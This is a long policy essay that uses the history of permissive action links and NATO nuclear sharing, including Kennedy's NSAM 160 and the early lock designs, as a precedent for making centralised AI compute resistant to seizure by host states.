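# Permissive Action Links and NATO Nuclear Sharing as Precedents for Seizure-Resistant AI Compute

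## Nuclear sharing, coded locks and the problem of seized AI chips

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock, built into or attached to a nuclear weapon, that stops anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many of those weapons were on the territory of NATO allies, and the US government feared, among other things, that a host government or rebel officers might seize them. Far fewer American weapons remain in Europe today, but they still have locks. They are kept there under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, which has begun to expand to new bases.

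One family of proposals for governing artificial intelligence raises a similar worry. Under these proposals, states would gather the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems into a small number of monitored sites, where other countries could check what the chips were doing. The country where a site was located, the host state, could use its police or army to seize it.

### Who holds the bombs and who may hand them over

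The first American atomic weapons reached Europe in 1954. At the peak, in 1971, the United States kept 7,300 there, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021). The US Atomic Energy Act bars the government from giving a nuclear weapon to another country. In peacetime, therefore, American personnel guard the bombs and keep physical custody of them, even on an ally's base beside the aircraft that the ally would use to drop them.

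The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, added an international ban on transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. NATO maintains in a February 2022 fact sheet that nuclear sharing complies with the treaty, because American and Soviet negotiators already knew about the arrangement and worded the text so that it was not prohibited. NATO says its members share the mission, the political responsibility and the decision-making, but not the weapons.

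An allied pilot could therefore fly a nuclear mission only after a wartime handover. Politically, that takes explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, the body in which every member except France discusses nuclear policy, and authorisation from the American President and the British Prime Minister. Orders then travel down two separate military channels. DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Department of Defense manual, sets out the sequence:

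1. Senior NATO commanders send the allied flying unit its authority to carry out the mission.
2. American commanders send the American unit that guards the bombs its authority to transfer and release them.
3. Once a valid order has come through both channels, the American unit hands the weapon to the allied unit.
4. The American unit keeps custody until it has an order authorising release. Transfer and release orders normally arrive together.

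Under the last step, if the transfer order came first, a bomb could apparently be with an allied unit while still in American custody. The manual also states that the requirement for positive control does not loosen in a crisis or war.

Neither an ally acting alone nor NATO's commanders have an authorised way to obtain a bomb. The American chain of command can release one but cannot, by itself, send an allied crew to drop it. These controls depend on people following the procedure. A government that had decided to take the bombs would send troops to the vault without waiting for a message on either channel.

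### Hosts and bases in 2026

Neither the United States nor NATO publishes the number of US nuclear bombs in Europe. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 100 to 120 were there in January 2026, all of them B61-12s, a guided version of the B61 gravity bomb that has replaced the older types. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 100. The two teams overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

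The bombs are stored in underground vaults at six long-standing bases and possibly a seventh. The host country's aircraft would carry them at most of the six. According to a June 2026 commentary in the newsletter walberque, only Aviano and Lakenheath permanently host American aircraft that can deliver the bombs.

| Host state | Base | Aircraft that would carry the bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | Belgian |
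| Germany | Büchel | German |
| Italy | Ghedi | Italian |
| Italy | Aviano | American |
| Netherlands | Volkel | Dutch |
| Turkey | Incirlik | No American nuclear-capable aircraft permanently based there |
| United Kingdom | RAF Lakenheath (bombs possibly present) | American |
| United Kingdom | RAF Marham (planned, from the early 2030s) | British |

Britain accounts for most of the recent change. In June 2025 its government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters, base them at Marham and join the sharing mission. Kristensen and Korda count this as making Britain the sixth host nation. Separately, the US Air Force is preparing Lakenheath for its own nuclear-armed fighters. McDowall and Kristensen (2026) used satellite images and planning documents in *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* to show builders extending a security fence there from 10 aircraft shelters to 22, each with a vault.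 That is one more shelter than in the secure area at Incirlik, the largest storage site in Europe for the past two decades.

It is unclear whether bombs have already arrived at Lakenheath. Many reports say that two transport flights delivered some in July 2025. McDowall and Kristensen find this hard to reconcile with the Air Force's own budget papers, according to which the base lacked the security needed to protect the weapons and the new barrier was not due to be finished until October 2029. *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press report, simply lists Britain among the countries where the weapons are deployed.

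More countries may host American nuclear weapons, though probably not soon. Polish officials spoke in favour of hosting them as recently as 2025. In June 2026, after the *Financial Times* reported that Washington was open to new host countries, Poland and Lithuania confirmed they were in talks about a nuclear role. But Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, denied any plan to host warheads and called that step "an extremely serious matter". *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* source as saying that an agreement was not imminent.

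### Guarding, unlocking, ordering and preventing accidents

The Defense Department defines a PAL as a device that requires "coded inputs to enable prearming circuitry". A weapon must go through a series of electrical steps before it can detonate, and the lock stops it at an early step unless the code is entered. The department says the lock is meant only to delay a deliberate unauthorised detonation, while making authorised use easy. Its manual groups the PAL with two other features a warhead may have: command disablement, which lets someone wreck critical parts of the weapon, and an active protection system, which may detect tampering and disable the weapon automatically. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States still holds the codes for the bombs in Europe.

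A weapon with a lock still needs guards, orders and safety devices, and these fail in different ways. An attacker who gets past the fences, vaults and soldiers has the weapon, whatever is in its electronics, and can start working on a bypass, a way to make it function without the code. The enabling code lets a crew arm the weapon but does not give them permission to arm or use it. Permission comes in a separate message, the release order, which does not enable the crew to arm the weapon without the code.

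Preventing accidents is also a separate problem. It concerns fires, crashes and faults, where nobody is trying to set the weapon off. A bomb could be very resistant to fire and have no lock at all. But the manual calls use control and safety "inseparable" because designers have to check every control feature against the safety requirements.

The construction at Lakenheath suggests that the Air Force does not treat coded locks as a reason to have fewer guards. The bombs bound for the base have coded locks, but the Air Force still wants a permanent barrier around all 22 shelters. According to its budget papers, the base could not take on the nuclear mission without the barrier. The British planning papers add patrol roads, vehicle barriers, gatehouses and camera towers. The locks are evidently there for the case in which the guards have already failed.

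### Why agreements would gather chips in a few places

AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. It appeals to people who want enforceable limits on AI because the chips are physical and countable, and few factories can make them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce advanced chips (below 14 nanometres) in 2023.

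*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) asks how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a deal on AI. The first step is to establish where the chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin immediately but requires physical access. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, for instance through the time they take to answer servers around the world. This is less intrusive, but the chips would need better protection because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

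Scher and Thiergart expect such monitoring to be politically difficult. They argue that centralising compute reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial, and they list centralising and tracking existing chips among the measures that have to start early. Scattered chips are also harder to monitor because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. A number of data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run that the agreement forbids, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small facilities. They would have far fewer sites to inspect if the chips were all in a few large ones.

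They write about verification, which they describe as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They leave enforcement aside, which is reasonable but means they don't address open seizure. Suppose a treaty places 100,000 chips in a monitored site and limits what they may be used for. Later, the host country gets a new government, or its existing one changes its mind, and it expels the inspectors and has its own engineers take over the site. Verification has worked, because the cameras go dark and every other party knows within hours, but the chips keep running.

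The host also gets a working site, with power, cooling and very fast connections between the chips. Training a large model currently requires such connections, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long argument for limiting AI through hardware, points out. Consolidation makes the chips easier to watch, but it also assembles them into the form most worth stealing. If the site stores model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the host gets a finished system as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring the data centre closely, which protects against theft by outsiders but does little against a state that takes the whole building.

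Arms controllers call this breakout, which means leaving an agreement and using the restricted capability before others can respond. The risk of breakout by a foreign host arises in international schemes and for any country that puts its chips on another country's land. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) instead examines a single project under the direct control of the US government, where the owner and the host would presumably be the same state. Its listed contingencies include stolen weights and internal power grabs.

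### Who has compared chip controls with permissive action links

The best-known comparison is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey by Sastry and colleagues of how governments could use their control over compute. They raised the possibility of chips that would need digital approval from several parties before an especially risky training run, and compared them to permissive action links on nuclear weapons. In making this comparison, they were considering a developer who proceeds without others' consent rather than a state that seizes a site full of chips.

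PALs are only a loose analogy for joint approval, because in Europe one government holds all the codes. The handover procedure in nuclear sharing, with its NATO and American channels, does resemble joint approval, but it is a rule for people to follow and involves no lock. The PAL is a better precedent for preventing seizure by a host, which was part of the reason Washington wanted the device.

Nobody appears to have published the comparison in that second form, though several writers come close. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, observes that commercial and strategic pressures often put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where they are open to theft and unauthorised use, and proposes building off-switches into the chips. He adds that such hardware could require cryptographic agreement from several parties before the chips run. *Hardware-Level Governance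 of AI Compute* draws on a different nuclear precedent, likening a registry of chips to the accounting that tracks nuclear material. Such accounting would reveal that chips had gone missing but would not stop them working.

*Keep the Future Human* describes the most specific version of shared control, in which a chip needs signed messages from *N* out of *M* governing parties. No group smaller than *N* can run the chips, and any *M* − *N* + 1 parties can keep them idle by refusing to sign. With a threshold of three out of five, a host that holds one key cannot operate the site alone, and any three parties can shut it down by refusing. NATO's handover in effect requires two out of two, so either channel can block it.

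How well such a scheme works against a host state depends on what the chip does by default. A chip that runs until it receives a stop signal will keep running for anyone who unplugs the network cable. If the chip instead stops unless it receives fresh approval, a state that seizes it is in roughly the same position as a thief with a locked bomb, who has the hardware but not the code. Designs of this kind include the offline licence, a signed permission that expires unless renewed. They are much less mature than the nuclear lock. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), mechanisms for enforcing limits on chips were still largely policy proposals as of July 2026, and engineers could not yet build from them.

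## Allied alert aircraft in 1960 and Kennedy's decision to lock the weapons

In 1960 the nuclear lock was still only a proposal. That November and December, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured American weapon sites in Europe. Congressman Chet Holifield led the group, which also included the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

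On 15 February 1961 Holifield sent the findings to the new President, John F. Kennedy. In the covering letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) reported visits to more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. It warned of accidental detonations and unauthorised use under a custody system it called "fictional".

### Guards on the alert aircraft

The committee was especially critical of quick-reaction alert, the practice of keeping aircraft armed and ready to take off within minutes. Some of these aircraft belonged to allies, had allied pilots, and already carried American bombs. The usual handover procedure therefore meant little, and only the Americans standing nearby kept the bombs in American custody.

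The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, who was leading a review of NATO policy for Kennedy. Jerome Wiesner, the President's science adviser, described a base where two F-84F fighter-bombers stood ready to leave within five minutes. The declassified text omits the country. Four guards, apparently from the host country's forces, stood outside a fence around the aircraft. Inside the fence, one American serviceman had custody of both bombs. One American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner thought it clear that the allied unit could take off with the bombs if it wanted to.

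Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, a memoir of the physicist, describes much the same situation at German bases. The obstacle to a rogue pilot was a lone American soldier at the end of the runway with an automatic rifle, whose job was to shoot at any aircraft that tried to leave with an American warhead. Garwin, also a weapons physicist, was writing about a friend more than fifty years later, and he had helped promote the lock inside the White House. But the 1961 memorandum supports his main point that an ally's armed aircraft might have only one or two Americans near them.

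Missile sites used a "two key" arrangement that was supposed to require both an American and an ally for a launch. Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official at the same briefing, told Acheson about a congressman who had found the American key hanging on the wall of a control room, where anyone present could have used it.

This also raised a legal problem. The Atomic Energy Act refers to "transfer" and "possession" of weapons but does not mention custody. Holifield thought the United States had in effect already transferred possession of the weapons on some alert aircraft, and that most of Congress did not know it. Wiesner told Acheson that the American military had been operating illegally. By September 1962 the committee found security much improved, including more careful selection and training of the American guards, but Holifield still wanted the government either to change the practice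 or to ask Congress to change the law.

### Where the idea of a lock came from

On 18 September 1962, Holifield explained the origin of the lock to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the transcript of this closed meeting, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), he recalled that the touring members had found only "token custody". They worried most about countries with unstable governments or strong Communist infiltration. Turkey's army had overthrown its government six months before the tour. Agnew then suggested an electronic device, with a master control in American hands, to guard against seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt".

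Agnew took the idea to Donald Cotter at the Sandia laboratory, who managed work on the Mk-7, one of the bombs in question. Holifield arranged for Agnew to meet Wiesner. According to Garwin, he, Wiesner and Wiesner's assistant, Spurgeon Keeny, then fast-tracked the lock. Fred Iklé and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation had already called for a coded lock in a 1958 report on accidental and unauthorised detonations, but Agnew learned about the report only in 2012.

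Stern had come to a similar device through different work, a six-month study of accidents and command failures in America's own nuclear forces. Most of what he told Acheson concerned accidents. Four weeks earlier a B-52 had lost a wing over North Carolina, and as one of its bombs fell, some of the bomb's safety devices moved into the armed position. Stern also said that the signal sending American bombers to their targets now included something the crew had to apply to the weapon, and that newer weapons would not work without it. He thought NATO could use the same principle.

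Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, went further than the eventual lock by suggesting that host countries have their own "Go" code, so that a strike would need two codes. Henry Owen of the State Department then asked about a three-party version and was told it would be "perfectly feasible" to build weapons that needed signals from NATO's supreme commander, the United States and the host country. Wohlstetter thought the hosts might eventually insist on something like this.

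A lock that required all three signals would have constrained both the host and the United States. A host that seized a bomb would have lacked two of the signals, and the United States could not have used a bomb on the host's territory without the host's agreement. The idea closely resembles the shared control that some people now propose for AI chips, in which every key is required. Such a lock does not appear among the options that went to Kennedy in 1962, and Holifield wanted a device that only Americans would control.

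A State Department lawyer reviewed Stern's proposal in July 1961. The resulting memorandum, *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), distinguishes custody of a weapon from control, in the sense of preventing its unauthorised use. A lock would help only with control, so it might not settle the legal dispute with the committee. But the lawyer expected that it would probably remove the main motive for seizing a weapon.

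He also noticed a gap in the military's plans. The Joint Chiefs had written that the American guards could destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands, but nothing similar about seizure by allies.

### Wiesner's four objectives

By the spring of 1962 the lock had become urgent because the number of weapons assigned to allied forces was about to rise sharply. The administration had largely stopped sending warheads for these forces when Kennedy took office. At a meeting on 1 May, recorded in *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), officials said he had decided to resume shipments. About 1,000 more warheads would bring the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July.

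Kennedy's conditions included giving top priority to fitting locks, starting with the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and withholding bombs for Turkish strike aircraft for the time being. But the new warheads could be deployed before the locks were fitted. Officials told the committee's staff director that they did not want detailed publicity about custody on alert aircraft until the locks had made it more effective.

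On 29 May Wiesner sent Kennedy a memorandum on what locks were available, how quickly they could be fitted and what they would cost. Kennedy's order of 6 June refers to it, and the two appear together in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner began with what a lock might be for. He listed four objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Safeguarding weapons against a single deranged person.
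2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces, in a period of high tension or in actual combat.
4. Making sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Existing measures already met the first objective, at least partly. Wiesner wrote that fully achieving the fourth would require further development, so that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

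The reason is presumably the time available to defeat the lock. A pilot who takes off without orders has to make the bomb work during one flight, so a lock that holds for a few hours is enough. A government that has captured a base can have engineers work on the bomb for months, and unless tampering wrecks the weapon, the lock is only a technical problem for them to solve.

Wiesner based his programme on the best equipment available and how fast the government could install it, rather than on any one objective. The Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. For bombs that were hard to convert, it proposed a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket as a stopgap. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch shells, would be kept in safes that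 could destroy their contents. The programme had no device for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon that infantry might carry close to the front.

He thought this equipment would add "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would certainly deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis. He treated the legal question as outside his review. So the programme was strong on the first and third objectives but incomplete on the fourth, the one closest to Holifield's fear of a colonels' revolt. It could still make seizure much less attractive, especially to anyone who wanted to use a bomb at once.

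### The five options and Kennedy's choice

Wiesner put three choices to Kennedy. The government could lock every weapon in the European theatre or only the most dangerous ones, such as those on alert aircraft. It could lock American forces' weapons or only those assigned to allies. And it could include or leave out weapons based in Britain. The White House papers combine these into five programmes:

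| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Estimated completion | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied alert aircraft (normally four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
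| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those for British systems in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | All weapons for allied forces, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | As IV, plus American weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

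Garwin remembers a much larger sum of $140 million, or $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons, but he says the White House calculated it only later. The 1962 memorandum is better evidence of what Kennedy saw when he decided.

Kennedy chose option V. In National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon that NATO commands already had or were due to receive, whether American or allied forces would use it. He ordered the Defense Secretary to draw up an installation schedule as soon as possible and the Atomic Energy Commission to start urgent research on more advanced locks. Wiesner had asked for that research to include self-destruction, so the government left the problem of seized weapons to researchers while it bought existing locks.

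NSAM 160 gives no reason for choosing the widest option, but cost was evidently not a major obstacle. Locking American weapons as well as allied ones added $13.2 million and eight months to option III. Wiesner called the cost relatively small and told Kennedy that he could decide on policy grounds alone.

Fairness between allies probably mattered. The National Security Archive's notes on the documents, reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, suggest that the government may have ruled out option I because it seemed inequitable. Locking only the allies' weapons would have signaled that Washington distrusted the Germans and Italians but not its own forces. In a similar recent case, the administration had decided not to give two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons to allied alert units, and it took them away from American alert units too. NSAM 160 also directed the Defense Secretary to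 consult the State Department about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies.

Officials also had reasons to worry about American officers. Stern had told Acheson that the military was not troubled by the possibility of losing its top commanders in a surprise attack, because it expected aircraft commanders to know that a war was on and to attack. He feared that an aircraft commander might see the mushroom cloud from a nuclear accident and think a war had started. The State Department lawyer also got the impression from the Joint Chiefs' papers that commanders who thought they were under attack would use their weapons almost automatically, without waiting for the President.

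Wiesner's third objective covers this danger, since it names "our own or allied military forces". Options I to III would have done nothing about American units. This seems to explain Kennedy's choice at least as well as tact towards the allies does, and both reasons supported the same choice.

In a talk on the history and design of the locks, Bellovin (2004) describes concern about allies using the weapons as the original motivation. That fits Agnew's suggestion and Holifield's account of it, though the purpose had broadened by June 1962.

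### The dispute over locking American-held weapons

Holifield supported locks on weapons within reach of allied forces but thought Kennedy had gone too far. He saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships or on others "completely in our own hands", where they might delay a response in a war. His committee also worried that the government was ordering locks for every system before it had any experience of using them.

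Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander in Europe, largely agreed. He accepted that the lock was useful in some places but saw little case for it where no foreigner could get at the weapons. He also warned that a device "hurried through" could in effect disarm American forces. Communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American units might be left with weapons they could not use.

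He had grounds for concern. On the tour, the committee had found a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander's headquarters in Paris. Wiesner had told Acheson that at another site messages took four hours.

Wiesner had already answered much of this in his memorandum. Any unit that could receive a "go code" could also receive the unlocking number, and a unit presumably had to be able to receive a go code if anyone was to control it at all. Senior commanders could hold the number, or they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the existing state of readiness. Wiesner also reported general agreement that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He conceded that managing the numbers could become very complex if each weapon had a different one.

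This reply is strong if units were supposed to wait for an order. A unit that could not be reached would then have no authority to fire, so the lock would take away nothing it was entitled to do. Lemnitzer's objection has force in two other cases. The order might get through without the number needed to unlock the weapons, or commanders might want cut-off units to be able to fire on their own judgement, which the lock would prevent. Wiesner and Stern regarded such independent action as one of the dangers.

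Releasing the numbers early also weakens the lock's protection, because once the American officer at an allied base knows the number, someone who captures the base can try to force it out of him. The lock would then protect least in a crisis, when the temptation to seize a weapon and the pressure to release the numbers would both be greatest.

The government also tried to fix the communications. *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962) contains the text of a briefing that Lemnitzer sent to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. The briefing lists NSAM 160 under nuclear problem areas and describes a study tracing the communications from every nuclear site back to the American headquarters in Europe. That headquarters was also to send practice release messages without warning and record whether they reached the weapon sites.

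The objection to locking weapons that only Americans could reach is sound if the lock is meant only to stop foreign seizure, since an aircraft carrier at sea has no host state. The objection fails if the lock is also meant to stop an American commander from firing too soon. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had wanted protection against saboteurs and spies, rather than a "fail safe type of thing". He and the White House were therefore to some extent arguing about different purposes for the same hardware.

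The committee's third complaint was that allies were being treated alike. On 14 May 1962, three weeks before NSAM 160, several members had written to Kennedy to reject what they called the concept of uniformity. They argued that NATO countries contributed different forces, and that the Atomic Energy Act required nuclear agreements to go to Congress one by one so that it could judge each on its merits. Lemnitzer, who had helped draft the NATO treaty, did not think uniformity was a main principle of the alliance either.

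Bundy had given the administration's answer at the White House briefing on the weapons themselves. He argued that forces with the same mission should have the same kinds of weapons, and that without a single nuclear position NATO might split into separate national nuclear forces. He admitted that parity was not an absolute rule.

Holifield's remarks on France show why it was convenient to lock all the weapons. Gunmen had recently fired on President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield feared that de Gaulle's death would bring chaos, perhaps with Communists or sympathisers of the Algerian terrorists in power. He considered Germany more stable. If Washington had used such judgements to decide which weapons to lock, it would have had to rank its allies by their likelihood of collapse and foresee changes of government. The allies could also have worked out the ranking from which weapons had locks.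 Locking all of them gave Washington less need to make these predictions.

### How the military came to accept the locks

The Joint Chiefs at first opposed any change. In 1961 they argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and the State Department lawyer found them suspicious of anything that might bypass the chain of command. Garwin says that the lock's first name, "preventive action link", met a lot of opposition, and that changing "preventive" to "permissive" largely overcame it. Bellovin gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link".

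The new name alone can't explain why the military came to accept the locks, because Stern was already talking about a "permissive link" in February 1961 and Lemnitzer was still objecting nineteen months later. Garwin's other explanation is more convincing. An Air Force commander realised that locks would let him deploy his weapons more widely and more safely. This answered the Joint Chiefs' argument. A lock might slightly slow the firing of one weapon, but the force as a whole would be readier if locks persuaded the President to allow more weapons near the front. Kennedy had already linked wider deployment to locks in spring 1962, when he decided to send out 1,000 more warheads on condition that locks followed.

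Agnew helped with the persuasion as scientific adviser to NATO's supreme commander in Paris from 1961 to 1964. Colleagues in the Defense Department had urged him to take the post so that he could overcome opposition to the lock there. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million, almost exactly Wiesner's estimate for option V. On 22 March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme in the government's top priority category.

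The argument that won over the Air Force commander also meant that more weapons could go to allied bases. Each weapon would be harder to misuse, but an attacker would have more to seize. The first locks lacked the self-destruct feature that Wiesner thought necessary against a captor with time to work on the weapon.

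## How the locks worked and how their codes were handled

The lock that Kennedy ordered in June 1962 began as a safety device. Around 1960, engineers were adding sensors to American warheads that kept the arming circuit open until they detected a distinctive motion, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Such a sensor is useless in an atomic demolition munition, a kind of nuclear land mine, because soldiers carry it into place. These weapons had a three-digit combination lock instead. In August 1959 the Defense Department asked the Sandia laboratory for an electromechanical replacement that soldiers could operate from a distance. By November 1960, when the congressional tour of Europe began, Sandia had four-digit prototypes. These dates come from a secret 1990 handbook by Sandia and the Defense Nuclear Agency, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) released with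 many deletions.

According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Sandia engineers Donald Cotter and Leon Smith briefed Harold Agnew on the switch in 1960, before he went on the tour. Stevens worked at Sandia for three decades but had no part in inventing the lock, so he relied on documents and colleagues. Don Wilkes, also at Sandia, had designed the switch to sit inside the weapon's case and close when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Stevens calls the pulses "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense".

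Agnew had therefore found a new use for an existing part, which helps explain why the first locks appeared so quickly. Air Force units guarding some missiles could get kits in 1961, about seven months after funding became available and before Kennedy's general order.

Sandia still kept the lock separate from the safety devices. Both are normally open switches in the arming circuit, but they need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. The lock's coded switch should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew can ready the weapon. Sandia assigned the two to different departments and did not let them share hardware. Entering the code was not supposed to remove the protection against accidents.

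### The lock designs

The simplest design was a mechanical combination lock. Depending on the weapon, it blocked the space where the crew had to insert firing parts, broke an electrical circuit, or prevented access to the arming controls. On the W33, an eight-inch artillery shell, it stopped the crew from loading the shell into the howitzer. The earliest locks had three digits, and some later ones had four so that two people could each know half the combination. By 1975 there were five-digit locks on demolition munitions, two types of artillery shell and two types of missile, according to the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975).

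The electromechanical locks were designated by letter, and Category A was for missiles. Before launch, a crew plugged a portable electronic box into the weapon and entered a code of four digits, or five in some accounts. The box and batteries that Sandia's engineers took to briefings in Washington weighed about 25 pounds.

The Category B lock was for bombs and used fewer wires, so crews could operate it from the cockpit. They could also check the code, change it, or relock the bomb. Relocking matters when a crisis ends without war, because the bombs would otherwise stay unlocked.

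Category C locks used a six-digit code and limited the number of wrong tries. Many accounts leave this category out, and it may have been a late version of Category B, though the 1990 handbook lists it separately.

Category D, originally designed for the Lance battlefield missile, could hold up to six six-digit codes, any of which would unlock the weapon. With only one code per weapon, commanders had to either give many weapons the same code, so that anyone who learned it could unlock them all, or give each weapon its own code and send a very long message in wartime. In a hypothetical grouping, a Category D bomb could hold one code shared by all the bombs in a country, another shared by its squadron's bombs and a third of its own. Commanders could then send a single code to unlock all the country's bombs, one squadron's or just one bomb. Other codes let crews practise without unlocking anything,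 disarm the weapon, or disable it.

The Category F lock, which was used on the Pershing II missile's warhead, works much like Category D but has a twelve-digit code. The handbook also lists a Category G lock on the ground-launched cruise missile but doesn't describe it.

| Lock | Code | Limit on wrong tries | Changing the code | Disabling functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | None reported | No published detail | None reported |
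| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | None reported | Resettable in the 1961 design | None reported |
| Category B | 4 digits | Later models only | Yes | None reported |
| Category C | 6 digits | Yes | No published detail | Weapon disabled after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | Up to six codes of 6 digits | Yes | Yes | Permanent lockout, and codes that disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Yes | Yes | Similar to Category D |

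### Guessing and picking

An attacker can defeat a lock either by picking it, which means finding the code, or by bypassing it. The crudest way to pick a lock is to guess the code. If the code has *d* digits and every combination is equally likely, an attacker who makes *k* different guesses succeeds with probability *k*/10^*d*.

The handbook does not give the number of wrong tries a modern lock allows, so the table below assumes ten for illustration. The last column shows what happens without a limit, if an attacker can enter one code every ten seconds.

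| Code length | Possible codes | Chance of success in ten tries | Time to try every code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 28 hours |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 116 days |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | About 317,000 years |

Even a four-digit code protects fairly well against guessing if the lock limits the number of tries, but without a limit, a government that seized a bomb could find the code over a weekend.

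Two features of real locks make guessing easier. A Category D lock that holds six valid codes is six times as likely to open on a random guess, so ten tries would succeed about 1 time in 17,000. And if two people each know half of a four-digit combination, either one has only 100 possibilities left to try, which takes less than 17 minutes at ten seconds each.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker can't learn anything about the code from the lock itself. Wilkes's switch was noisy, and engineers realised that the sound might reveal the code. According to Stevens, Sandia sent a prototype to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers, who spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same division as Wilkes, was not satisfied, and after experiments that Stevens calls highly imaginative, he found a way to pick the code.

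Sandia then made such attacks a regular part of its work and called them "blackhatting". Stevens notes that Kane's success fit poorly with the idea that testers should be independent of designers. Kane was a close colleague of the designer, and he succeeded because he understood small electromechanical switches very well. For the next round, Sandia also hired two outside organisations, the Stanford Research Institute and the firm Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, which worked on the problem from July 1963 to November 1965.

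### Going around the lock

None of these figures applies to a bypass, because someone who goes around a lock never enters a code. Adding digits to the code does not stop someone from bypassing the lock through exposed wiring. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver write in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that designers saw bypass as the real challenge from the start.

Designers first protected the switch by making it hard to reach. In January 1961, Agnew's laboratory, Los Alamos, proposed putting a coded receiver in a relatively inaccessible part of the weapon and connecting it by cable to a socket near the surface. A crew could enter the code from outside, but an intruder trying to reach the switch would have to take the bomb apart and reassemble it. One designer, quoted by Bellovin, compared a bypass to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Designers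 also put misleading markings on some switches to hide their purpose from anyone without the manual.

Hiding the switch only delays an attacker. Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who relied on public sources, concludes that bypassing the early locks was difficult but possible. Those locks therefore did not meet Wiesner's fourth objective, to make a seized weapon permanently unusable.

From 1961, the Livermore laboratory worked on a system that would make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its lock. Some later designs wrapped the lock, or the entire weapon, in a protective skin, and piercing the skin automatically caused irreparable damage. Because a failed attempt ruins the weapon, a captor can learn by trial and error only with several weapons, and must be willing to lose most of them. People working on AI chips have proposed similar tamper responses.

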